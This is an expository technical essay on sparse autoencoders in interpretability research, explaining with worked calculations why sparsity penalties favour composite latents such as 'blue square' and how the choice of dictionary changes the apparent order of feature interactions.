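# Composite latents in sparse dictionaries: how one latent for two features changes the order of an interaction

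## Sparse dictionaries, composite latents and the blue square example

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions that researchers learn from a neural network's internal activity, hoping that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise in the input, such as a colour or a shape. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these directions as units of description. They ask what each unit does and how the units act together, and the answers depend on which units the dictionary contains. One dictionary can have separate units for "blue" and "square", while another has a single unit for "blue square". An effect that takes two units to describe in the first dictionary may take only one in the second.

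Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use an example with coloured shapes that they credit to Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose that a network sees one shape at a time, either a circle, a square or a triangle, in red, green or blue. Six units are enough to describe every input, three for the colours and three for the shapes, and each input switches on two of them. Nine units, one for each coloured shape, can also describe every input, and each input then switches on only one. The nine-unit set therefore keeps fewer units active at a time, which the usual training method rewards.

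The example predates sparse dictionaries. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, took coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, who used them to compare ways neurons might code a stimulus. One of Thorpe's codes has a neuron for every pair of shape and colour, and another has separate neurons for shapes and for colours. Olah pointed out that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the neurons, tuned to detect some property) will easily detect "red" in the first code by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though no single neuron there represents red. A probe that detects a property is therefore only weak evidence that the code has a unit for it.

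### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so its activation vector has 512 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

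Most work in the field therefore looks for directions: particular patterns across all the neurons of a layer. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near "queen". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea down compactly. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers is a weighted sum of feature vectors,

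$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i ,$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of length one that stands for one feature and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the input at hand. On this picture a blue square produces some amount of the "blue" direction plus some amount of the "square" direction.

Nothing in the formula keeps $m$, the number of features, below $n$, the number of dimensions. Superposition is the name for the case where $m$ is larger. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The price shows up when one tries to measure a feature by taking the inner product of $x$ with its direction:

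$$\langle x, v_i\rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \langle v_j, v_i\rangle .$$

The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small as long as most of the $a_j$ are zero on any given input, which is why superposition goes together with features that are rarely present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than two, despite the interference this caused.

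A plain sum also loses information about how features are combined. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which produces the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. Coloured shapes have this problem when a picture contains two of them, because a blue square with a red circle adds up to the same vector as a blue circle with a red square. A network that has to tell those pictures apart needs something beyond the six directions for colours and shapes, and a separate direction for "blue square" would be one option. A "blue square" unit in a dictionary may therefore be a product of the training method or match something in the network, and the unit alone is not enough to determine which.

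### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher the directions $v_i$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of candidates from a large number of activation vectors. It has two parts, which Leask and colleagues write as

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation vector into $m$ activation values $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$. The function $\sigma$ makes sure that none of them is negative and that many are exactly zero; the simplest choice, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, on the right, builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Written out by columns, the decoder's part is

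$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

which has the same form as the sum of features above, apart from the constant offset. Each learned unit $i$ is a latent. It has an activation value $f_i(x)$ that changes from input to input and a decoder direction $d_i$ that stays fixed, and it is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$. The dictionary size is the number of latents, $m$ in these equations (from here on $m$ counts latents, which need not match the features one for one).

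Training lowers a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) .$$

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Some designs add another term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

There are two common ways to measure how sparse a set of activation values is. L0 counts the active latents on an input, while L1 adds up their activation values:

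$$L_0 = \#\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) .$$

When people call a code sparse, they usually mean that its L0 is low. But L0 changes in jumps and gives training no gradient, so the original design penalizes L1 instead. An SAE could then halve its penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving all its activation values and doubling the length of all its decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. A different design, TopK, has no L1 penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activation values on each input and sets the rest to zero, which limits L0 directly.

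One dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 49,152 latents, of which about 42 are active on an average input. Researchers choose the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries with from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. Going from six latents to nine in the coloured-shapes example is also a change in dictionary size.

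The loss depends only on the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues say explicitly that their training does not use a direction's effect on the model's output, and they use those effects only afterwards, to check the latents. Training therefore does not take into account whether describing a downstream effect will require one latent or two.

### Two senses of "basis"

People in the field often call a dictionary a basis. Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete" basis, meaning one with more directions than neurons, and Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, compare "each SAE basis" with alternatives. They use the word loosely, for a set of directions chosen to describe things. In linear algebra, a basis is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A basis of an $n$-dimensional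 space always has exactly $n$ directions, so a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't be one.

The coloured shapes show what goes missing. Assume, for the sake of illustration, that the six directions for colours and shapes all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and that each of the nine composite directions points along the sum of its colour and its shape. (A composite latent is one that is active when two or more simpler features are present together.) The six directions are then a strict basis of a six-dimensional space. The nine composite ones lie in the same space and span only five of its dimensions, because they are tied together by identities such as

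$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square} .$$

This is the same ambiguity as in the two-object picture. With the nine-latent dictionary, that picture has two codes, each with two latents active at equal strength, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either. If one dictionary contains all fifteen directions, even a lone blue square becomes ambiguous. It can be encoded as the composite latent alone, as "blue" and "square" together, or as a blend of these.

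*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that when many codes are consistent with the same data, a further principle is needed to choose among them, and the usual one is sparsity. A trained encoder returns a single code for each activation vector, but that code depends on the selection principle and the other latents in the dictionary as well as on the vector. The amount of blue in an activation vector is therefore not fixed until the rest of the dictionary is specified.

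### One effect of a pair, or one effect of a single unit

Ma and colleagues begin by asking whether one can predict the joint effect of latents on a model's behaviour by adding their individual effects. If one cannot, the latents interact. The example below uses invented values for a network that outputs a single score.

| Input | Active in the six-latent dictionary | Active in the nine-latent dictionary | Score |
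|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | red, circle | red circle | 0 |
| Blue circle | blue, circle | blue circle | 1 |
| Red square | red, square | red square | 1 |
| Blue square | blue, square | blue square | 5 |

Starting from the red circle, a change of colour to blue adds 1 and a change of shape to square adds 1. Both changes together should then give 2. The network gives 5, and the surplus is

$$5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3 .$$

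With the six-latent dictionary, no separate effects for "blue" and "square" can reproduce the four scores, so the description needs an extra term that applies only when both latents are active. The nine-latent dictionary doesn't need this term, because its "blue square" latent has an effect of 5 and the others have effects of 0 or 1. Both columns describe the same network with the same scores. Olah similarly observed that, in the code with one neuron for every pair, a later neuron can use a simple weighted sum to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which it couldn't do from separate neurons for colour and shape.

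The interaction order of an effect is the largest number of units whose joint presence is needed to describe it. The response to blue squares therefore has order two in the dictionary where the surplus is the effect of a pair of units, and order one in the dictionary where it is the effect of a single unit.

Ma and colleagues have measured how far additivity depends on the choice of directions in real language models. For each prompt, they removed various subsets of the 16 most active latents' contributions from the activation vector and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a first-order model, which only adds up separate effects, and computed the share of the variation it failed to explain. They repeated this after randomly rotating the 16 contributions within their span, keeping their sum fixed. In all 18 combinations of language model and behaviour, the first-order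 model left less variation unexplained with the SAE's own directions than with the rotated ones. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2 per cent with the SAE's directions and 12 per cent with the rotated ones.

That result is good evidence that the amount of interaction one finds depends on the directions used to describe it, since the network and the activation vectors were the same throughout. It is less informative about blue squares, because a random rotation produces arbitrary mixtures, whereas a composite latent replaces two meaningful directions with a third meaningful one. A small unexplained share could mean that the features behind the latents really do combine additively. It could also mean that some latents are composites that already include the interactions, so the first-order model does well because it treats each interacting pair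 as a single unit.

### Why "atomic" needs support

An atomic feature is a property that we treat as indivisible in a given setting. In toy data, the experimenter decides which features exist, so it is reasonable to treat "blue" and "square" as the real units and attribute the effect to the pair. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody has a list of its atomic features.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary size were unlimited. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they doubt that SAEs find one. Opinions still differ on whether latents are atomic. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, states that their latents often capture atomic concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of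 Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that sparsity encourages one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle" when the two often occur together. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) treats a latent as atomic if it represents a single coherent concept from a single underlying subspace, and notes that SAE training does not guarantee this. The loss supports Levinson's point, because it has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none that measures whether a latent could be divided.

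Part of the disagreement may come from how people judge a latent. They usually check whether the inputs on which it is active have something recognisable in common, and a "blue square" latent would pass that test easily. Wattenberg and Viégas found a likely example of such a composite in Bricken and colleagues' published catalogue. It has no latent for English prepositions in general, but it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Both are easy to interpret and look like combinations of features.

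Smith has a more basic doubt about whether there are simple concepts to find. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, or whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple. Smith therefore uses "atom" for a direction in the network and "feature" for a concept, which leaves open whether a given atom stands for anything simple. Smith also repeats a remark by Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, that a large enough dictionary could just learn one latent for every datapoint, and nobody would call those latents atomic. Smith wrote the essay to criticize the strong feature hypothesis, roughly the view that a network's whole computation consists of directions that each stand for one interpretable concept. In a later review, Smith thought the essay's title should have called the hypothesis wrong outright, but still granted that SAEs are useful for exploration.

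The word "atomic" is still useful if one says what a feature is atomic relative to. "Blue" is atomic among the nine coloured shapes because the experimenter draws only one shade of blue. If the pictures used both navy and azure, "blue" could itself be divided.

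## Why a sparsity penalty favours one latent for two features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a composite latent simply because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, explained this with a layer that has three features and an SAE that has three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Till argued that instead of the desired one latent per feature, the SAE may learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and a composite latent for the two together, which leaves none for feature 3.

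The composite latent lowers the sparsity penalty because one active latent replaces two whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. This requires exclusive coding, in which the atomic latents switch off whenever the composite is active. Till noted that the penalty would not fall if all three latents were active together. With the composite, the SAE can no longer reconstruct feature 3, but Till claims that the lower penalty can outweigh this loss if feature 3 is rare enough and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is high enough. Till gave no figures for either condition, but one can calculate them for simple cases.

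### The cost of a blue square in L1 and L0

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $v_b$ and $v_s$ be the directions for "blue" and "square", and let each feature have size 1 when it is present. A blue square then produces the activation vector $x = v_b + v_s$, which has length $\sqrt2$. Two atomic latents reconstruct it with an activation value of 1 each, so L0 and L1 are both 2. A composite latent has the decoder direction $(v_b + v_s)/\sqrt2$, because decoder directions must have length one, so it needs an activation value of $\sqrt2$. Its L0 is 1 and its L1 is about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which favours the composite because its L0 is lower by 1 and its L1 is lower by $2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.59$.

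The L1 saving follows from a general bound. If the active latents reconstruct $x$ exactly, and we leave out the decoder's constant offset, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i f_i = L_1 .$$

L1 can therefore never be lower than the length of the activation vector $x$, and it equals that length only if every active latent points along $x$. For an input with $k$ features of size 1 at right angles to each other, the atomic latents give an L1 of $k$, while the minimum is $\sqrt{k}$, so the gap widens as more features occur together.

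So L1 favours latents that point along vectors that occur in the data. If "blue" often occurs by itself, these vectors include the direction for blue, which helps explain how L1 can produce atomic latents at all. Among the coloured shapes, blue never occurs without a shape, and the vectors that occur are the nine composites. A reader made much the same point in a comment under Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, and gave the same ratio of 2 to $\sqrt2$ between the activations that the two kinds of latent need.

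The penalty favours composites even when the features are independent, for example when blue things are square no more often than chance. Leask and colleagues cite several earlier predictions of this. Correlation changes only how often a composite reduces the number of active latents. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares an SAE that has latents for two features A and B with one that has exclusive latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the frequencies of the features and $p_{AB}$ is the frequency with which they occur together, the exclusive latents reduce the average L0 from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$. For two independent features that are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, it falls only from 0.20 to 0.19. If half of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other's, it falls to 0.15.

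### An encoder that can produce this code

It isn't obvious that an encoder with only weighted sums and a ReLU can make the atomic latents switch off at the right moments. A reader of Till's post asked for weights that would do it, and another reader supplied them. Write $b$ and $s$ for the amounts of blue and square, which the encoder can obtain as the inner products of $x$ with $v_b$ and $v_s$. The three latents are then

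$$\mathrm{relu}(b - s), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(s - b), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(b + s - 1).$$

| Input | $b$ | $s$ | $\mathrm{relu}(b-s)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(s-b)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(b+s-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue and square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first latent subtracts the amount of square, so it is active for blue only when square is absent. The third has a threshold that a single feature can't exceed. If the third latent's decoder direction has length one, its encoder weights and constant must be multiplied by $\sqrt2$. The reconstruction is then exact for all four inputs, and each input activates at most one latent.

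The construction depends on the features being binary: each is either absent or present with size 1. If blue and square are both present with size 0.4, then $b - s$ is zero and $b + s - 1$ is negative, so all three latents are off and neither feature is reconstructed. A real SAE would have to compromise on features whose sizes vary, and the sparsity penalty for such features also differs between L1 and L0.

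### Unequal sizes, and L1 against TopK

Suppose that the input contains blue in amount $b$ and square in a smaller amount $s$. A composite latent that mixes the two equally can carry all of the square and an equal amount of the blue, with an activation value of $\sqrt2\,s$. The atomic "blue" latent has to supply the rest, $b - s$. Altogether this costs

$$L_1 = (b - s) + \sqrt2\, s = (b + s) - (2 - \sqrt2)\, s .$$

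The L1 saving over two atomic latents is $(2-\sqrt2)$ times the smaller size. With sizes $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, L1 falls from 1.5 to about 1.21. L0 doesn't change, because two latents are active either way.

So an L1 penalty favours an equal-parts composite over a range of proportions, provided that the encoder can compute the right activation. The ideal activation is proportional to the smaller of $b$ and $s$, which a single ReLU latent can't compute exactly when both vary. An L0 penalty favours a composite only if its direction matches the proportions in the input. A latent with two parts blue to one part square would reconstruct this example by itself, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 1.12.

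TopK training changes the incentive in another way, because an SAE gains nothing by using fewer than the $k$ latents it is allowed. If $k$ is large enough for every feature on an input to have its own latent, a composite has no advantage on that input, since the atomic latents already reconstruct it perfectly. If $k$ is too small, a composite can reduce the reconstruction error by capturing some of what the SAE would otherwise leave out. In the example with $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, an SAE limited to one latent leaves a squared error of 0.25 with "blue" and 0.125 with the equal-parts composite.

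*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an SAE that has two latents, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and may activate only one latent per input. The second latent points along feature 2, and the first may point along feature 1 or lean towards feature 2. If the two features sometimes occur together, the squared error is lowest when the first latent leans somewhat towards feature 2.

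A short calculation with unit-size features shows why any amount of co-occurrence is enough. Let $P_1$ be the frequency of feature 1 alone and $P_{12}$ the frequency of both together, and tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ towards feature 2. The error on these inputs is then

$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A sufficiently small tilt always helps, because for small $\theta$ the harm on inputs with feature 1 alone grows with $\theta^2$, while the benefit on joint inputs grows with $\theta$. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$, which gives a tilt of less than six degrees if feature 1 occurs alone ten times as often as it occurs with feature 2. The tilted latent still mostly represents feature 1 and is active when feature 1 occurs alone, unlike a "blue square" latent, which is active only for the combination. A limit on L0 can therefore distort the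 direction of an atomic latent without creating a separate composite.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

According to the longer online version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a spare latent could represent either a rarely used direction that the dictionary still lacks or the combination of two features that it already has. Which option lowers the loss more depends on how often each would be used and on $\lambda$.

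For an estimate, we assume that the loss is squared error plus $\lambda$ times L1, that all features have size 1 and are orthogonal, and that the encoder always finds the best activations for its dictionary. We ignore the decoder's offset. The dictionary already has a latent each for "blue" and "square", which occur together with frequency $p$. It has none for a third feature, which occurs with frequency $q$.

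Consider the missing feature first. Without a latent, it adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs. With a latent at activation value $f$, it adds $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. (An L1 penalty makes it worthwhile to reconstruct features slightly too small.) The loss is then $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, so the average gain from the new latent is

$$q\left(1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = q\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

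Now use the latent for "blue square" instead. The two atomic latents have a combined loss of $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ on a blue square. The composite's loss is $(\sqrt2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = \sqrt2 - \lambda/2$ and then equals $\sqrt2\,\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. The average gain is the difference between the two losses times $p$:

$$p\left[\lambda\,(2 - \sqrt2) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right].$$

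The composite is better if this gain is larger than the gain from the missing feature. The table gives both gains per occurrence and the ratio at which they break even.

| $\lambda$ | Gain from the composite | Gain from the missing feature | The composite wins if $p/q$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 0.990 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.903 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.563 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.74 |

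At $\lambda = 0.1$, blue squares must be about 16 times as common as the missing feature for the penalty to favour the composite latent. Feature frequencies in a large model could easily differ by more than this. Two independent features that are each present on 10 per cent of inputs occur together on 1 per cent, so at this $\lambda$ the penalty would favour their composite over a latent for any missing feature that occurs on fewer than about one input in 1,600.

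The values of $\lambda$ in the table are meaningful only relative to the size of the features. For features of size $m$, the relevant number is $\lambda/m$, so the same $\lambda$ effectively penalises faint features more heavily than strong ones.

These figures support Till's claim that a rare feature can lose its place in the dictionary, and give some support to a further claim that there may be no good setting for $\lambda$. A lower $\lambda$ protects rare features, since the break-even ratio rises quickly as $\lambda$ falls. But the composite's gain stays positive however small $\lambda$ gets, so any latent without a better use can still lower the loss by becoming a composite. Till also worried that a low $\lambda$ weakens the pressure to give features their own latents. The calculation can't address that, because it assumes that "blue" and "square" already have theirs. As evidence that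 no setting works well, Till cited the widespread feature splitting in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues at every penalty weight they tried, but splitting may have other causes.

With TopK, the break-even ratio can be much lower. Suppose only one latent may be active. A blue square then leaves an error of 1 with the atomic latents and none with the composite. A latent for the missing feature likewise reduces the error from 1 to 0 when that feature occurs by itself. The composite is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is greater than $q$. If two latents may be active, the composite doesn't reduce the error, so a latent for the missing feature is always better.

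Till also considered the obvious remedy, a larger dictionary. A fourth latent would make room for feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the SAE might use the extra latent for a second composite with a different mixture. The L1 accounting suggests that this second composite saves much less than the first. In the example with $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the equal-parts composite saves about 0.29, and a latent with exactly the right proportions saves only another 0.09. Only the second composite lowers L0 in this example, from two active latents to one.

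### One latent for every input pattern

If a dictionary may grow without limit, the same reasoning leads to the extreme that Gao described, with one latent for every distinct input. A commenter on Till's post observed that, with infinite width and data, an SAE could have perfect reconstruction and the best possible L0 and L1. Every input would have an L0 of 1, and its L1 would equal the length of its activation vector, the minimum that the triangle inequality allows. The commenter added that this would discard all the structure in the data. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes is already at this limit. A blue square and a blue circle share no latent, although their decoder directions still overlap. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith compares such a catalogue to the naming scheme of a character in a Borges story, who gives every whole number its own name and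 cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system.

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty binary features that can occur in any combination need 20 atomic latents, but 1,048,575 latents if each non-empty combination has its own. Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could reach the limit of one latent per input, because a latent for one input would also respond to nearby inputs unless all inputs had the same length.

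For binary features the encoder has no such difficulty. Let $S$ be a set of features and let $b_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The latent

$$\mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} b_i - \sum_{i \notin S} b_i - |S| + 1\Big)$$

equals 1 when exactly the features in $S$ are present and 0 for every other combination. The encoder for blue and square above is the case with two features. Till's doubt does apply to features of varying size. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out an input only if a flat cut separates that input from all the others. That is impossible for an input that lies between other inputs.

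### The description-length reply

L0 counts how many latents are active but leaves out the cost of specifying which ones. That cost grows with the dictionary, and Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that one should include it. They treat an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to someone else: the sender transmits the decoder once, and then a code for each vector. The best SAE, for a given accuracy, is the one that needs the fewest bits. This is the principle of minimum description length, which they offer as a form of Occam's razor. For an SAE with $D$ latents, the code for one vector takes at most about

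$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for one activation value and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which latent it belongs to.

In the coloured-shapes example all features have size 1, so the sender only has to say which latents are active. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, naming one of nine latents takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Naming any two of six latents takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits, since there are 15 possible pairs. But six of those pairs, such as red with blue, never occur, because colours exclude one another and so do shapes. A code that uses this fact only has to name one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits, the same as the nine-latent dictionary. The composites therefore halve L0 but save no bits over that code.

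But Ayonrinde and colleagues don't generally allow the code to use such knowledge. They want people to be able to understand each latent separately, so they add up the latents' separate entropies. A latent that is on with frequency $p$ has entropy $H(p)$, the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on. The six-latent dictionary then needs $6H(1/3) \approx 5.51$ bits and the nine-latent one $9H(1/9) \approx 4.53$, so the dictionary of composites needs fewer bits even though colour and shape are independent. Whether description length favours "blue" and "square" here therefore depends on whether the code may treat the three colours as a group.

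Their own example has two binary features that don't belong to any larger group, and there the measure does what they want. They find that it favours separate latents when the correlation between the features is low and exclusive latents when it is high. Two features with a frequency of 10 per cent each illustrate the difference:

| Overlap | Average L0, separate latents | Average L0, exclusive latents | Bits, separate latents | Bits, exclusive latents |
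|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (both on 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Half shared (both on 5% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

L0 favours the exclusive latents in both rows, but description length favours them only in the second. Distinguishing the two rows this way seems sensible, because a combination that occurs much more often than chance carries information about the data that the separate features don't.

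The dictionary also has to be transmitted. If each direction consists of six numbers at 7 bits each, the three extra directions in the nine-latent dictionary add 126 bits. This dictionary saves 0.74 bits per input compared with the code for any two of six, so it makes up for the extra bits after about 170 inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore leave out the bits needed to transmit the decoder when there is a lot of data.

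The paper shouldn't leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary at the limit of one latent per input, because the dictionary then grows with the data. In its GPT-2 example, an openly available SAE with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active at a time, needs about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), while sending the model's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but its formula gives only about 2,006. When a reader of the online version asked about the figure, one of the authors explained that they had multiplied the roughly 1,999 bits for naming the latent by the 7 bits for its activation value, instead of adding them as the formula does.

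As the reply pointed out, even the corrected figure is above 1,405. The margin is now much smaller, though, and the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect while the other two are exact. A real dataset also contains far fewer sequences than are possible. With a billion tokens and one latent for each, a latent's name takes about 30 bits and the code for a token about 37. But the sender also has to transmit a direction of 768 numbers for each latent, which is used only once. Including these directions brings the total per token above the 5,376 bits needed to send its vector directly, which rules out giving every token its own latent.

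Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various widths and sparsities on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the description lengths of those with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits. Narrow, dense ones had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length was in between, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits. This is encouraging evidence that minimising description length can avoid memorised examples where L0 alone would favour them, but it comes from one small dataset, and nobody has a list of MNIST's true features to check the strokes against.

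### The lowest loss and the trained dictionary

These calculations compare finished dictionaries. They show that an atomic dictionary often doesn't have the lowest loss, but training may still stop there or at some other dictionary. Gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss, so the outcome also depends on whether a series of such changes can lead from one dictionary to the other.

For an L1 penalty and binary features there is one. Suppose that the dictionary has good latents for "blue" and "square" and a spare latent that already points in the "blue square" direction. Let $t$ go gradually from 0 to 1 in the encoder

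$$\mathrm{relu}(b - t s), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(s - t b), \qquad \sqrt2\;\mathrm{relu}\big(t(b + s - 1)\big).$$

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $t$. On a blue square, L1 falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt2$, so even a small step towards the composite lowers the loss. L0 first rises from 2 to 3, because all three latents are active until $t$ reaches 1. A method that limits L0 directly therefore can't follow this route unless its limit allows three active latents. The calculation assumes that the spare latent already points in the right direction. Whether it does depends on how training begins and on what else the latent could represent.

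Trained SAEs sometimes miss the lowest loss. In a comment on the experiments of Anders and colleagues, Till pointed out that few of their SAEs had come close to the best solution for their own training loss, and suspected that they were stuck in local minima because they had so few parameters. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a more extreme case. Merging nested features, where one feature occurs only together with the other, was already known to give the lowest loss in a two-feature case. In 200 training runs on synthetic data, however, Plascencia found no merged features and no run that recovered the full set of true ones. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times too many active latents, most of whose directions were far from any true feature. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations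 of settings, so they don't rule out merging under the other settings.

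## How the choice of dictionary changes the order of an interaction

A short formula can describe any response to two binary features. Let $b$ be 1 if the input is blue and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be 1 if it is square and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be some output of the network, such as a score. Then

$$f = w_0 + w_b\, b + w_s\, s + w_{bs}\, bs .$$

The product $bs$ equals 1 only for a blue square, so $w_{bs}$ is whatever a blue square adds beyond the separate effects of blue and square. Higher powers are unnecessary because $b^2 = b$. There are four possible inputs, and their four responses determine the four weights. The last weight is

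$$w_{bs} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

the same calculation that gave a surplus of 3 in the example with red circles and blue squares.

The interaction order is the number of variables in the largest product that has a non-zero weight. Mathematicians who study functions of yes-or-no inputs (Boolean functions) call this number the degree, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines it in the same way. The definition works because there is only one way to write a function as a weighted sum of these products. O'Donnell (2014) proves this in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* for any number of inputs, provided that every combination of input values is allowed. Composite latents break that condition, because a "blue square" latent can't be active on an input that isn't blue.

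### Three codings of one response

Take the invented weights $w_0 = 0$, $w_b = 1$, $w_s = 2$ and $w_{bs} = 3$. The response is then 0 if neither feature is present, 1 for blue alone, 2 for square alone and 6 for both. Assume also that every latent has an activation value of 1 when it is active. Three dictionaries give three formulas for the same four responses:

| Latents | Active on a blue square | Formula for the response | Order |
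|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ and $s$ | $b$ and $s$ | $b + 2s + 3bs$ | 2 |
| $b$, $s$ and a composite $c = bs$ | all three | $b + 2s + 3c$ | 1 |
| $b' = b - bs$, $s' = s - bs$ and $c = bs$ | $c$ | $b' + 2s' + 6c$ | 1 |

In the second dictionary, the atomic latents keep firing alongside the composite. The formula in the table has order one, but it is no longer the only correct formula, because $c$, $bs$, $bc$, $sc$ and $bsc$ all have the same value on every input. Any five weights on these terms that add up to 3 reproduce the response, so it can also be written with order two or three. Choosing a single order requires an extra rule, such as taking the lowest order that fits.

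This problem also arises in genetics. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, point out that if two mutations always occur together, nobody can calculate their independent effects, because the equations have infinitely many solutions.

An experimenter can sometimes distinguish between the two formulas by switching latents off individually, as Ma and colleagues did. If the contribution of "blue" is removed on a blue square and the other two latents are left on, the formula $b + 2s + 3c$ predicts a response of 5, while $b + 2s + 3bs$ predicts 2. The result would be evidence about how the network uses the directions. But the activation vector being tested may never occur on a real input, so the result can't show that one formula describes the real inputs better than the other.

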